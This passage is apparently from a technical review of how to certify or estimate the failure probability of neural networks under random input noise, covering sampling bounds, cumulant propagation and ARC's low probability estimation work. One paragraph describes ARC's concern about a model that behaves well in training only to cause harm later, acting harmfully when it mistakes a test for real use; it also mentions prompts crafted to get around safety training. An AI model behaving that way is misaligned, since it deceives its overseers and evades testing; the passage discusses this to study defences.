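| CIFAR-10, 4 convolutional layers | 3,072 | 3% | 0% (120 s) | 33% (85 s) |

Input splitting works better with five inputs, and splitting on units works much better with hundreds of inputs. The number of branches depends on how many units could be on or off, which grows with width, depth and noise, and doesn't depend directly on the number of pixels. The noise in these experiments was very small. For MNIST, 99.7% of the noise vectors were shorter than 0.02, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.0007 per pixel, or less than a fifth of one grey level if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

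BaB-prob requires bounded inputs, so Wang and Tsiotras truncate the Gaussian to the ball that contains 99.7% of its probability. A guaranteed probability of 0.95 under the truncated noise becomes 0.95 × 0.997, or about 0.947, under the full Gaussian, a small loss at this level.

Calculating the probability of a branch is slow in high dimensions, so the algorithm estimates it from 100,000 random draws. It uses Bernstein's inequality to calculate β, the chance that the estimate is misleading, which was below 10⁻⁴ in more than 99.5% of the tasks settled. The formula for β counts only the final check, although the algorithm checks after every split and stops at the first success. With 1,000 checks, the chance that at least one of them is misleading could be up to 1,000 times as large.

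If we are willing to sample, we can more simply run the network itself on the 100,000 noisy images, which a GPU can do in seconds. If it is right on 95.3% of them, we can conclude with β = 10⁻⁴ that the true rate is at least 95%. Wang and Tsiotras used a sampling tool to get the reference answers in their smallest experiments. Splitting on units offers a stronger guarantee than plain testing only if we calculate the branch probabilities with a proven error bound.

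### Exact limits on a failure rate

Suppose we run the network on N independent random inputs and see k failures. The Clopper–Pearson upper limit on the true failure rate is the value of p that solves

P(at most k failures in N runs, if the true rate is p) = β.

If the true rate is above this limit, a result at least as good as the one we saw had probability less than β. The calculation uses the exact binomial distribution, so it is valid for every N. With k = 0 it gives the 3/N rule. For 10,000 runs and β = 0.05, the limit is 0.0003 with no failures and 0.0011 with five. For β = 10⁻⁶, they are 0.0014 and 0.0025.

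The number of runs needed depends much more strongly on δ than on β. If no run fails, we need about ln(1/β)/δ runs to conclude with confidence 1 − β that the failure probability is at most δ. For δ = 0.001, lowering β from 0.05 to 10⁻⁹ raises the number of runs only from 3,000 to 20,700, whereas halving δ doubles it.

δ and β also describe different kinds of error. If δ is 0.001 and the certificate is correct, up to one input in a thousand fails, and each new input carries the same risk. β limits the chance that the samples lead to a wrong certificate, and running the network on more inputs later doesn't change the certificate. If we certify 1,000 photographs separately with β = 0.01, up to ten of the certificates may be wrong on average. With plain testing, a wrong certificate is unlikely to be far off. For β = 0.05, if the true failure rate is ten times the limit we report, the chance of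 seeing no failures is about 10⁻¹³.

### Fitting a band to the samples

Counting failures ignores how close the other outputs came to failing. In *Data-Driven Certification*, Anderson and Sojoudi use the outputs themselves. They choose a family of shapes in the output space, such as balls, and look for one that contains every sampled output and stays as far as possible inside the safe region. If this search is a convex optimisation problem with q adjustable parameters, and

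N ≥ (2/δ)(ln(1/β) + q),

then with probability at least 1 − β the chosen shape contains a new output with probability at least 1 − δ. If the whole shape is safe, we have a certificate.

Their first example is a neural network that controls a system of ten linked nodes. Each of the controller's links fails with probability 0.2, and the output is the final state of two nodes. A disc in the plane has three parameters, two for its centre and one for its radius, so with δ = 0.05 and β = 10⁻⁵ the formula requires 581 samples. Solving the problem took about 15 seconds on a laptop, and the resulting disc was entirely safe. When they added a heavy penalty for large discs, the new disc located the output more precisely, but it couldn't certify the controller because part of the disc was unsafe.

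Plain testing would need only 225 runs without a failure for the same δ and β. The disc needs more samples because it was fitted to the data, and a shape with more parameters can fit the samples closely but cover new outputs less well.

If we need only a lower limit on one margin, we can use the lowest sampled margin. Let r be the value that the margin falls below with probability δ. The lowest of N sampled margins is above r only if all N are above it, which happens with probability (1 − δ)ᴺ. Setting this probability to β = 10⁻⁶ for 10,000 samples gives δ ≈ 0.14%. So, except with probability β, at most 0.14% of new inputs fall below the lowest sampled margin. The Lipschitz bound, centred on the average of the same number of samples, reached one in a million because it also used a proved limit on the network's slope.

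Anderson and Sojoudi's method can also combine sampling with a linear relaxation. It replaces the deeper layers with linear bounds and computes only the first few layers exactly for each sample. This reduces the computation per sample but loosens the certificate.

### Sampled ranges inside a linear relaxation

Marzari and colleagues combine the two the other way round. Their method, PT-LiRPA, runs the network on points drawn uniformly from the box around a clean input and records the smallest and largest pre-activation of every unit. CROWN then uses these as the units' ranges. In the earlier example with two inputs, where the true minimum of the output is −33, sampling 10,000 points raises the lower bound from −42 to −34.4.

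Marzari and colleagues offer two guarantees for the sampled ranges. The weaker one covers only a fraction R of the box. According to their lemma, n samples give a range that contains at least a fraction R of a unit's values with confidence 1 − Rⁿ. But that formula is for a limit on one side, like the lowest margin above. The confidence for a range with two ends is

1 − nRⁿ⁻¹ + (n − 1)Rⁿ.

For R = 0.999 and n = 4,603, their formula gives 99% confidence, but the correct one gives 94.4%. For one unit, increasing n to about 6,640 restores 99% confidence. But a network has many units, and their ranges must all hold at once. For 2,000 units, 350,000 samples and 99% confidence, the corrected formula and a union bound guarantee only that about 91% of the box lies within every range.

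The stronger guarantee is meant to cover the whole box. The method widens each range by an amount that depends on the spacing of the most extreme sampled values. It uses extreme value theory, which describes how the largest and smallest of many samples behave. The theory applies in the limit as the number of samples grows, and assumes that the extremes follow a particular type of distribution. It doesn't bound the error for 350,000 samples, so the stated confidence is approximate. When Marzari and colleagues applied the widening directly to the output in the two-input example, the upper end was 18.83, slightly below the true maximum of 18.89.

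With this widening and 350,000 samples, PT-LiRPA certified a radius of 0.0558 on the two-layer MNIST network with 1,024 units per layer, almost the same as PROVEN's 0.0556. On the three-layer network, it certified 0.0665, compared with PROVEN's 0.0352. The sampling took less than half a second per network.

However, these radii are for different claims. PROVEN's risk of 0.01% is a δ, the probability that a random input changes the decision. Marzari and colleagues claim that no input in the box changes the decision, with a confidence of at least 99%. They describe this confidence as consistent with PROVEN's settings, but the remaining 1% is a β, the probability that the samples were misleading.

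Their samples are uniform, but the weaker guarantee requires only independent samples. For Gaussian noise, we could sample from the Gaussian, add the probability of leaving any range to δ, and assign the chance of misleading samples to β.

### Sample averages in Chernoff's bound

In *CC-Cert*, Pautov, Tursynbek and colleagues (2021) try to show that a classifier's failure probability is very small using a few thousand samples. They consider random changes to an image, such as rotations or changes in brightness, but the same argument applies to Gaussian noise. Let Z be the largest change in any class's predicted probability, and let d be half the gap between the two highest probabilities for the clean image. The decision can't change while Z is below d. By Chernoff's method, P(Z ≥ d) is at most exp(−td) · E[exp(tZ)] for every t > 0. Since E[exp(tZ)] is unknown, they estimate it by averaging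 exp(tZ) over 200 random changes, then choose whichever of 500 values of t between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁴ gives the smallest bound. They do this 30 times, using 6,000 samples in all, and divide the largest result by 0.9.

The danger is that all 30 averages may be too low. Their theorem limits the probability of this to

(1 + 200 × 0.1²/C²)⁻³⁰,

where C is the coefficient of variation of exp(tZ), its standard deviation divided by its mean. The theorem assumes that C is about 1. The probability of a misleading result is then at most 3⁻³⁰, or about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵.

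Rare large failures break this assumption. Suppose that Z is 1 with probability 10⁻⁴ and 0 otherwise, and that d is 0.4, so the true failure probability is 10⁻⁴. The probability that none of the 6,000 samples is a failure is 0.9999⁶⁰⁰⁰, or 55%. In that case every average is exactly 1, the best t is 10⁴, and the method gives a failure probability of about exp(−4,000), which is less than 10⁻¹⁷⁰⁰.

At t = 10⁴, the true C is about 100, and the theorem guarantees only that the chance of a misleading result is at most 99.4%, which is correct but useless here. We can't detect the problem from the samples, because their own coefficient of variation is zero. To keep C at or below 1 in this example, we would have to restrict t to at most about 4.6. The bound could then be no lower than exp(−0.4 × 4.6), or 0.16, and we would already need to know the failure probability to find that limit on t.

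The exact binomial limit is correct for the same data. After 6,000 runs without a failure, it is 0.0005 for β = 0.05, which is above the true rate of 0.0001. Pautov and colleagues find that their method gives smaller bounds from fewer samples than the binomial limit does, and they explain that it uses the size of Z as well as the number of failures. The size of Z helps only if moderate values are evidence about extreme ones, and the method doesn't guarantee this. Without assuming it, 6,000 runs can't show that the failure probability is as low as 10⁻¹⁰, because a network that fails on one input in 10,000 will pass all 6,000 runs more than half the time.

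Pautov and colleagues' results suggest that this may matter in practice. For combined changes of scale and brightness on CIFAR-10, they certified 10.4% of the images at a failure probability below 10⁻¹⁰, but only 10.2% were classified correctly at every point of a grid of such changes. On MNIST the figures were 13.4% and 13.0%. If both percentages refer to the same 500 images, at least one certified CIFAR-10 image and two certified MNIST images were misclassified at some point of a fairly coarse grid.

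## Estimating the output distribution without a proof

For a deep network, proved bounds are often too loose to use, and plain testing can't measure very small failure probabilities. The alternative is to calculate an approximate output distribution from the weights and use it to estimate the failure probability. This estimate is not a bound, so it can be above or below the true probability, and the calculation doesn't show which.

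### Means and covariances, layer by layer

With a Gaussian input, the first layer's pre-activations are exactly normal, so we can calculate the mean vector μ and covariance matrix Σ of its features. If the second layer has weight matrix W and bias vector b, its pre-activations have mean Wμ + b and covariance matrix WΣWᵀ. Both are still exact, but these pre-activations are no longer normal, so the formulas we used for the first layer's features don't hold exactly for the second layer's.

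Wright and colleagues use the formulas anyway. They treat the pre-activations of every layer as jointly normal and repeat the two steps until they reach the output. Each pre-activation is a sum over many features, so the central limit theorem makes normality plausible when the features aren't too dependent. However, Wright and colleagues leave a theory of when the approximation works to future research.

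One test of the method used a convolutional network trained on MNIST, with Gaussian noise with a random covariance matrix added to test images. On average over 200 trials, the calculated means of the ten scores were within about 0.1% of those from 75,000 samples, and the variances were within 1%. The sampled variances were on average 38% to 73% higher than those calculated by an earlier method, which approximates the network by a piecewise linear function.

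Wright and colleagues calculate covariances from a truncated series. Kuang and Lin (2026), in *Exact Gaussian Moment Matching for Residual Networks*, replace the series with exact formulas for several activation functions, including ReLU and GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. The formulas also cover layers that add a linear function of the input to the output, but not the attention layers used in language models.

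Kuang and Lin prove that halving the input noise divides their error bound by 16, while the error from replacing the network with a linear function generally falls only by a factor of four. They measure error by comparing the means of smooth test functions whose first four derivatives are bounded. A tail probability is the mean of a step function, which isn't smooth, so the theorem doesn't cover it. The theorem also requires a smooth activation function, which rules out ReLU, and doesn't specify the constants in the bound.

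With larger noise the method can fail completely, as Kuang and Lin show with a two-layer example. The first unit outputs 2 if the input is positive and 0 otherwise. The second switches on if the first unit's output is above 3, which never happens. The first unit's output has mean 1 and variance 1, and the method treats it as a normal variable with that mean and variance, so it estimates a 2.3% probability that the second unit switches on. If we lower the threshold to 1.9, the method instead underestimates the probability, giving 18% when the true value is 50%.

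Kuang and Lin suggest using the method to estimate how often noise makes a classifier choose a wrong class. If the margin has calculated mean m and standard deviation s, the estimate is Φ(−m/s). For one hidden layer, m and s are exact, so this is the normal approximation from the section on means and variances. In case C, that approximation was 10,000 times too small at t = 10.

### Cumulants

To do better, we need to know how far each layer is from normal, and cumulants measure this. The first cumulant of a variable is its mean and the second is its variance. The third, κ₃, is the mean of the cubed deviation, and the fourth, κ₄, is the mean of the fourth power of the deviation minus three times the squared variance. For a normal variable, every cumulant from the third onwards is zero.

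Several variables also have joint cumulants. The joint cumulant of two variables is their covariance, and that of three is the mean of the product of their deviations from their means. A joint cumulant is zero if the variables split into two groups that are independent of each other. From the third order up, it is also zero if the variables are jointly normal.

Adding many independent features makes the higher cumulants less important. A single ReLU feature with a standard normal pre-activation has a third cumulant of 0.326 and a skewness (the third cumulant divided by the cube of the standard deviation) of 1.64. In case A, the cumulants of the 100 independent terms add, so the output's third cumulant is 100 × 0.1³ × 0.326 = 0.033 and its skewness is 0.16. In case B, where all the units are identical, the skewness is still 1.64.

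### Cumulant propagation

Wu and colleagues, most of them at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research organisation, estimate the mean output of a single network for a standard Gaussian input by carrying all the cumulants up to some order K through the network. The network has n inputs, L hidden layers of n units and no biases, and its weights are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 2/n. The input has mean 0 and identity covariance, and all its higher cumulants are zero.

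A linear layer transforms cumulants exactly. If Z = WX, then for the third order

κ[Zᵢ, Zⱼ, Zₖ] = Σ WᵢₚWⱼ_qWₖᵣ κ[Xₚ, X_q, Xᵣ],

where the sum runs over all p, q and r. Other orders follow the same pattern. If we multiply by one copy of W at a time, order k takes about n^(k+1) operations.

The activation function requires an approximation. Wu and colleagues expand it in Hermite polynomials, using each unit's own mean and variance. Every cumulant of the features then becomes a sum of products of Hermite coefficients and cumulants of the pre-activations. For the mean of one feature, the sum begins

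E[φ(Z)] = G(μ) + G⁽³⁾(μ)κ₃/6 + G⁽⁴⁾(μ)κ₄/24 + …

Here G(μ) is the mean the feature would have if Z were normal with mean μ and the same variance, and G⁽³⁾ and G⁽⁴⁾ are G's third and fourth derivatives. The first term is the estimate Wright and colleagues use, and the other terms correct it for the pre-activation's departure from a normal distribution.

The main terms in the covariance of two different units are those of the earlier series in powers of the covariance of their pre-activations. In a wide random network, the pre-activation covariance is typically of order 1/√n, or about 0.06 for n = 256, so the terms after the leading one quickly become negligible.

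This reasoning fails when the same unit appears twice. A unit's variance is its covariance with itself, which doesn't shrink as the network gets wider. For a ReLU unit with a standard normal pre-activation, the leading term gives a variance of 0.25. The true variance is 0.341, so the leading term is 27% too low at any width.

Wu and colleagues therefore calculate the variance directly, as the mean of φ(Z)² minus the square of the mean of φ(Z). For higher orders they treat φ², φ³ and so on as separate activation functions, so that no cumulant they expand repeats a unit. If K is odd, they also keep one number that summarises the cumulants of order K + 1 in which units appear in pairs, because those cumulants are too large to ignore. For K = 1, this number is the total variance of the layer.

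The method drops everything else above order K. For large n, the mean squared error shrinks like 1/nᴷ. In an experiment that omitted both the special treatment of repeated units and the extra number for odd K, the error did not shrink as the width increased.

### A factor of n over sampling

Sampling takes about 1/ε² runs to reach a mean squared error of ε², and each run takes about n² operations, for a total of order n²/ε². Wu and colleagues prove that cumulant propagation can reach an error of the same order in about n/ε² operations, fewer by a factor of n.

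The theorem assumes independent normal weights, polynomial activation functions and a fixed number of layers. It also requires ε² to be at most of order 1/n² and at least some fixed power of 1/n. The result describes what happens as n grows and leaves the constants unspecified, so it doesn't guarantee an advantage at any particular width.

Wu and colleagues save computation by storing the cumulants compactly. For K ≥ 3, they represent the nᴷ joint cumulants of order K with about nᴷ⁻¹ numbers and keep this form through every layer, which reduces the calculation from about nᴷ⁺¹ operations to about nᴷ. Sampling takes about nᴷ⁺² operations to reduce the error to 1/nᴷ, so at exactly that error their method needs fewer operations by a factor of order n². The theorem guarantees only a factor of n because K must be a whole number, so a target error between two powers of 1/n requires the larger K.

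### Experiments at width 256

The experiments used ReLU networks, which the theorem doesn't cover. Wu and colleagues compared their estimates with averages over 17 billion samples, on five random networks for each setting.

With two hidden layers, the compact version of cumulant propagation was about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling, in arithmetic operations needed to reach a given error. With four hidden layers, it was about 10 to 100 times as efficient. With eight, it did worse than sampling once K reached 4. Results for GELU and tanh were similar. Quasi-Monte Carlo sampling, which spreads the samples more evenly than random draws, improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of at most about 10.

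The estimate becomes less accurate with depth because each layer adds its own approximation errors and passes on earlier ones. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the mean squared error grows no faster than (L/n)ᴷ, and their measurements roughly follow this. At that rate, with K = 4, going from two to eight hidden layers would multiply the error by 4⁴ = 256. By the leading terms of their operation counts, the calculation would also take about 12 times as long, while sampling would take only three times as long. Together, these changes would reduce the advantage over sampling about 1,000-fold, enough to cancel the whole gain at two layers.

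The advantage is also smaller in practice than the operation counts imply. Wu and colleagues count the operations an optimised program would need, and their own code is slower. In measured time, their code generally compared less well with sampling, though it still beat sampling on networks with two hidden layers.

### Rare events

ARC uses "low probability estimation" to mean estimating probabilities too small to measure by sampling. Wu and colleagues tested their method on this problem in the experiment mentioned earlier, where the rare event is a pre-activation above 3. They replaced the last of four activation layers with a threshold function that outputs 1 above 3 and 0 otherwise, so each unit's mean output is the probability that its pre-activation exceeds 3.

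They used K = 3, which took about as many operations as running the network on 5,695 samples. Sampling begins to fail for probabilities around 1/5,695, or 0.00018. At probabilities 100 times smaller, about two in a million, 5,695 samples have only about a 1% chance of containing the event. Cumulant propagation still had a relative error below 30% there, measured as the root mean squared error divided by the root mean squared probability. It remained the best of the methods tested until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times smaller than 1/5,695.

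Part of the improvement came from calculating the cumulants instead of estimating them from samples. Wu and colleagues got less accurate results when they used sample estimates of the first three cumulants of the final pre-activations in the same formula for the threshold.

At still smaller probabilities, no method was much better than guessing zero. Higher-order terms in the series for the mean of a feature matter more for events further out in the tail, which helps explain this. For a threshold unit, the first two terms are the normal tail and the standard correction for skewness, and together they gave a probability almost 30 times too small in case A.

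### Why the estimate is not a certificate

A certificate must bound the failure probability of a particular network. Wu and colleagues' theorem bounds the squared error only on average over random weights, so it doesn't cover a trained network.

ARC's summary *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes a method that starts from a normal approximation and corrects it with the lowest-order cumulants. It explains that training can make particular higher-order cumulants much more important, but the method omits these by truncating.

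An artificial example shows how serious this can be. Suppose a network has ten independent standard normal inputs and a hidden layer of 1,023 units, one for every product of one or more of the inputs' signs (+1 or −1). Each unit has mean 0 and variance 1, and no two are correlated. Their sum is 1,023 when all ten inputs are positive, which happens with probability 1/1,024, and −1 otherwise. But the sum has a standard deviation of 32, so a normal approximation with the exact mean and variance gives a probability of about 10⁻²²⁴ for reaching 1,023. In five thousand test runs, the event would occur at least once with 99% probability.

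Increasing K doesn't solve the problem in general. For example, K independent random signs and their product make K + 1 signs, any K of which are independent. All their cumulants up to order K therefore match those of K + 1 independent signs. Yet the product of all K + 1 is always +1, while for independent signs it would be −1 half the time.

Going through the network one layer at a time causes a further difficulty. ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* describes a network whose first layer takes an input x and outputs both x and h(x), where h is a complicated function that looks random and equals 1 for half of all inputs and 0 for the rest. The second layer calculates h(x) again from x and checks whether the two values agree, which they always do. But a simple model of the first layer's output can't represent how h(x) depends on x, so it treats the two values as independent coin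 flips and estimates the probability of agreement as 0.5. ARC considers the layer-by-layer approach fundamentally flawed for this reason and thinks a better method would have to model all the layers together.

### The presumption of independence

ARC's argument for such estimates starts from the presumption of independence, which Christiano, Neyman and Xu set out in 2022. We treat quantities as independent unless we know a reason they aren't, and revise the estimate when we find one. In cases B and C, assuming independence led to false bounds. Here independence is only a starting point, which we correct with covariances and higher cumulants.

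ARC gives the example of a disaster that requires 20 features of a network to be active at once, each of which is active with probability 1/100. If the features are independent, the probability of the disaster is 10⁻⁴⁰, which is too small to measure by sampling. If a single pattern in the input activates all 20, the probability is 1/100. The accuracy of the estimate therefore depends on how well we search for common causes.

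Another of ARC's examples is a logical formula made of clauses, each containing three variables, any of which may be negated. A random assignment of true and false satisfies a given clause with probability 7/8. If we treat 100 clauses as independent, the probability of satisfying all of them is (7/8)¹⁰⁰, or 1.6 × 10⁻⁶. This is exactly the average over formulas whose variables are negated at random. But if every clause contains the same variable without negation, the true probability is at least 1/2.

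A trained network resembles the chosen formula because training selected its weights. ARC accepts that treating such a network as random would give a terrible estimate. It also accepts that accurate estimation is at least NP-hard in general, so we can't expect an efficient method that works for every network.

Estimating a trained network's output distribution without a proof may be feasible because training is itself efficient, so information about how it selected the weights is available. An estimation method could start with the random network and update its estimate after each training step. Wu and colleagues conjecture that, with access to this history, a calculation from the weights can match or beat any other way of estimating, including sampling. The intuition is that choosing what to check should never be worse than checking at random.

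They call the conjecture bold. It would imply, for example, that we could estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another without having them play. Even for random networks, nobody knows whether such a method can match sampling when the number of layers grows, or when the width is fixed and the required error tends to zero.

### Training against rare disasters

ARC wants these estimates mainly for training. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss on sampled inputs. A disastrous output may be so rare that it never occurs in the samples, in which case training does nothing to prevent it. An estimate calculated from the weights could assign such an output a small but positive probability, and training could then reduce that probability.

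ARC is particularly concerned about a model that behaves well in training only so that it can cause harm later. Such a model might occasionally mistake a test for real use and act harmfully. Even if these mistakes were too rare for testers to find, a good estimate of their probability would distinguish the model from a harmless one. Making that estimate would also require a program that recognises harmful actions, and ARC doesn't yet know how to build a reliable enough one.

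Wu and colleagues tried the training idea on a very small problem. They trained a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16, both with four hidden layers, by reducing a calculated estimate of the difference between their outputs. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training with a similar number of operations, possibly because the errors from random sampling tend to cancel over many training steps, while the calculated estimate may be wrong in the same direction each time.

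A proved upper bound on the failure probability has an advantage over an estimate in training, because lowering the bound improves the guarantee. When training lowers an estimate, the true probability may have fallen, or the weights may have moved to where the estimate is too low.

### Very small trained networks

*AlgZoo* is a collection of trained networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters that ARC published as test cases. The networks ARC has studied most take a sequence of independent standard normal numbers and are trained to output the position of the second largest. ARC aims to calculate their accuracy from the weights with no more computation than sampling would need for the same error.

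| Parameters | Numbers in the sequence | Accuracy | Best calculation compared with sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 99.99% | much more efficient |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | about equal |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | not competitive |

For the 10-parameter network, ARC examined each linear piece separately. The network compares two numbers, and its decision boundary almost coincides with the line where they are equal. In the pieces that contain the boundary, the weights on the two numbers differ by about one part in 2,048. A Gaussian input is equally likely to point in any direction, so the angle between the boundary and the line gives an error rate of about 1/(2π × 2,048), or one in 13,000. This estimate is very close to the measured rate, and sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs to be as precise.

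The number of linear pieces grows too quickly for this to work on larger networks. For the 32-parameter network, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of cases. For the 432-parameter network, it found that 5 of the 16 hidden units roughly keep track of the largest number so far and related maxima. ARC's researchers used the same idea to build a network by hand that is 99% accurate. But they couldn't turn this partial understanding into a good estimate of the trained network's accuracy, and ARC would regard such an estimate as a major breakthrough.

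### Language models

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, also from ARC, tests low probability estimation on trained language models with one, two and four layers. The inputs are random sequences of tokens (words or parts of words) rather than Gaussian vectors. The task is to estimate how often the model ranks a particular token as most likely to come next. The true probabilities, between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, came from 4.3 billion runs of each model on each of eight input distributions. Each estimation method was allowed about 65,000 runs.

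One method records the vector of activations just before the model's output for each of 65,000 real samples and splits each vector into two uncorrelated parts. Following the presumption of independence, it then treats the two parts as independent and combines every first part with every second part. This produces more than four billion artificial samples.

The competing approach is importance sampling. We draw inputs from a different distribution that makes the rare output more likely, then weight each input that produces this output by the ratio of its original probability to its new one. The resulting estimate of the output's probability is correct on average. The experiments used two versions, both guided by the model's gradients.

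The score for a true probability p and an estimate q was p/q − ln(p/q) − 1, which is zero when q equals p. An estimate five times too low scores 2.4, and one five times too high scores 0.8. The average scores on the four-layer model were as follows.

| Method | Average score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Same estimate for every token | 2.62 |
| Normal approximation | 2.48 |
| Splitting the activations | 2.16 |
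| Importance sampling, tokens chosen independently | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, tokens chosen jointly | 1.48 |

Both versions of importance sampling also beat the splitting method on average on the smaller models. With many more samples, the splitting method improved but levelled off at a worse score than importance sampling, so its assumption of independence was limiting it. All the scores are somewhat better than they would be in real use, because each method's output went through a correction fitted to the known probabilities of other tokens, which wouldn't normally be available.

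ARC still sees a reason to look for alternatives to importance sampling, because importance sampling can give a positive estimate only if it finds an input that produces the rare output. Suppose a model calculates SHA-256, a cryptographic function that turns any input into 256 bits that look random. Finding an input that produces a given output is computationally infeasible, so importance sampling would return zero, whereas treating the output bits as independent coin flips gives an estimate of 2⁻²⁵⁶.

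## The premises of the guarantee, and what happens when each fails

A proved certificate is correct whenever its premises hold, unlike the estimates in the last section, which can be wrong even when every assumption about the input holds. The premises concern the inputs, the people who supply them and the computer that runs the network. The calculations below use a certificate with δ = 10⁻⁶ and a standard Gaussian input vector, with 784 coordinates where the dimension matters.

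### The inputs have the assumed distribution

If the true inputs have the assumed covariance but their mean is off by s standard deviations of the noise, the failure probability is at most Φ(−4.75 + s), by the Gaussian shift lemma. This bound is 0.00009 for s = 1, 0.003 for s = 2 and 0.04 for s = 3. A shift of 3 may be invisible. For example, if the noise on each of 784 pixels has standard deviation 0.01, brightening every pixel by 0.0011, about a quarter of one grey level, shifts the mean by that much.

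A shift of s changes the output of a network with Lipschitz constant L by at most Ls. Widening the Lipschitz band from 5.26L to 8.26L therefore covers every shift up to 3.

If the mean is right but every coordinate has twice the assumed variance, the probability of a failure set can be much larger than calculated. A half-space with an assumed probability of 10⁻⁶ begins 4.75 assumed standard deviations from the mean, or 3.36 true standard deviations, so its true probability is about 0.0004. The increase can be far greater for other failure sets. The set of inputs longer than 33.3 has probability at most 10⁻⁶ under the assumed distribution. With twice the variance, a typical input has length 39.6, so nearly every input is in the set.

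If we know an upper limit on the true variance, we can use that limit in the Lipschitz bound. A limit of twice the assumed variance widens the band by a factor of √2. We have to check the mean output separately, because doubling the variance can move it by as much as 11.6L.

A more general repair compares the assumed density p with the true density q. If q(x) is at most M times p(x) at every x, integrating over the failure set shows that the true failure probability is at most Mδ, where δ is the bound under p. With M = 100, a guarantee of one in a million becomes one in 10,000. But M grows quickly with the number of coordinates. If the 784 pixels are independent and each one's true density is up to 1% above its assumed density, M can be as large as 1.01⁷⁸⁴, or about 2,400.

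For two Gaussian distributions with different means, the ratio q/p has no upper limit, but it is very large only for unusual inputs. We can choose any M and count the inputs where the ratio exceeds M as failures:

true failure probability ≤ Mδ + Q(q(x)/p(x) > M),

where Q is the probability under the true distribution. For a shift of 3, taking M = 25,000 gives 0.025 + 0.030 = 0.055, which is not much above the exact limit of 0.04.

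None of these repairs helps if we have no idea how the distribution might change. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* warns that a shift can make rare bad outputs much more likely, especially when someone chooses the shift, as with prompts designed to get around a language model's safety training.

We could also add the gap between the two distributions to δ. If no event's probability differs by more than τ between them, the failure probability is at most δ + τ. Ebrahim and colleagues bound the false-alarm rate of DeepGOF-1 in a similar way, because the test simulates from a fitted risk model instead of the unknown true one. For a nominal rate of 5%, the part of the bound they could measure was about 19% in one design, although the false-alarm rate in simulations was close to 5%. With δ = 10⁻⁶ this approach is hopeless, because we would have to show that τ is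 also about one in a million.

### Which data are close enough to Gaussian

Sensor noise may be close to Gaussian for physical reasons. Photographs are not Gaussian, but in some respects they behave as if they were. Gaussian universality means that, in high dimensions, replacing the data with Gaussian vectors that have the same means and covariances leaves some property of a trained model unchanged. According to *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026), a central result is Hu and Lu's proof that, for models with random nonlinear features, this holds for the training error and the error on new data.

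Ghane, Bao and colleagues trained linear classifiers on images from diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image in many small steps (*Gaussian Universality for Diffusion Models*, 2025). The test error matched the error on a mixture of Gaussian distributions with the same mean and covariance for each class. The match was surprising because the images' covariance matrices violate an assumption of the existing theorems. The paper also reviews earlier experiments with linear models, where the match was close on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes) but not on unprocessed CIFAR-10 images.

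Universality depends on the task, even on MNIST. In *Characterization of Gaussian Universality Breakdown in High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Minimization*, Yaakoubi, Louart and colleagues (2026) trained a linear classifier to separate the digits 3 and 6 from 4 and 7. Its scores were clearly not normal, and Gaussian data with the same mean and covariance gave a substantially different error.

Their analysis suggests why. For much high-dimensional data, w·x is close to normal for most directions w, but training may pick one of the exceptions. Yaakoubi and colleagues approximate the score by μ·x plus an independent normal variable, where μ is the average of the trained weights over possible training sets. The score is then normal only if μ·x is. Training tends to align μ with the structure that separates the classes, which is often where the data are least Gaussian. (The derivation relies on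 a conjectured extension of a theorem about Gaussian data.)

Universality is too weak for a certificate even where it holds. The experiments compare average error rates, and the theorems describe limits in high dimensions, so we cannot use either to determine whether an event has probability 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁴.

Ahnouch and Elaachak (2026), in *Whitening Inverts the Hierarchy*, show that the tails of real data can differ from a Gaussian's. They used the image network CLIP to represent each of 5,000 photographs as a vector of 768 numbers, called an embedding. They then whitened the embeddings, that is, transformed them linearly so that the coordinates had mean 0, variance 1 and no correlation. In groups of 250 images, 98.7% of the coordinates passed a standard test of normality, but only 26.4% passed when all 5,000 images were tested together, compared with 96.4% for Gaussian data. By their approximate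 formula, a test needs about 216/γ² samples to reject a coordinate with excess kurtosis γ (a measure of how heavy its tails are, which is zero for a normal variable). The average coordinate here needs about 1,100 samples.

The joint distribution is much further from Gaussian than the individual coordinates are. By the Poincaré inequality, the length of a standard Gaussian vector has a standard deviation of at most 1. For the whitened embeddings it was 3.9. Under a Gaussian certificate, at most one input in a million would have a length above 33.0, but 33.0 is only 1.4 measured standard deviations above the mean length. Ahnouch and Elaachak found the same problem in six image networks, where the standard deviation was 5.9 to 7.6 times that of Gaussian data with the same mean and covariance. They trace it to a scale that varies from image to image and multiplies many coordinates together. They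 also give a correction for the length's distribution, but 5,000 samples alone can't locate a threshold that one input in a million exceeds.

*Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2025) reports similar evidence from a separate test, which checks whether rotating the embeddings leaves their distribution unchanged, as it does for a standard Gaussian vector. CLIP embeddings of ImageNet photographs failed the test, while embeddings of pure noise images passed.

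### Lipschitz images of Gaussian vectors

The inputs don't have to be Gaussian if they are a Lipschitz function of a Gaussian vector. Suppose x = G(z), where z is a standard Gaussian vector and G has Lipschitz constant L_G. Then the classifier's output f(G(z)) is a function of z with Lipschitz constant at most L·L_G, so the Gaussian concentration inequality applies with L·L_G in place of L.

Many image generators have this form. *Random Matrix Theory Proves that Deep Learning Representations of GAN-data Behave as Gaussian Mixtures* (2020) applies the argument to generative adversarial networks (GANs), which turn a Gaussian vector into an image in one pass, and to the features other networks compute from those images. For diffusion models, *On the Statistical Capacity of Deep Generative Models* (Tam and Dunson, 2025) combines the noise from all the steps into one long Gaussian vector. The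 constant in its bound contains the product of the steps' Lipschitz constants, which can be enormous. Ghane and colleagues avoid this growth for models whose steps bring points closer together, but their bound has a small extra term.

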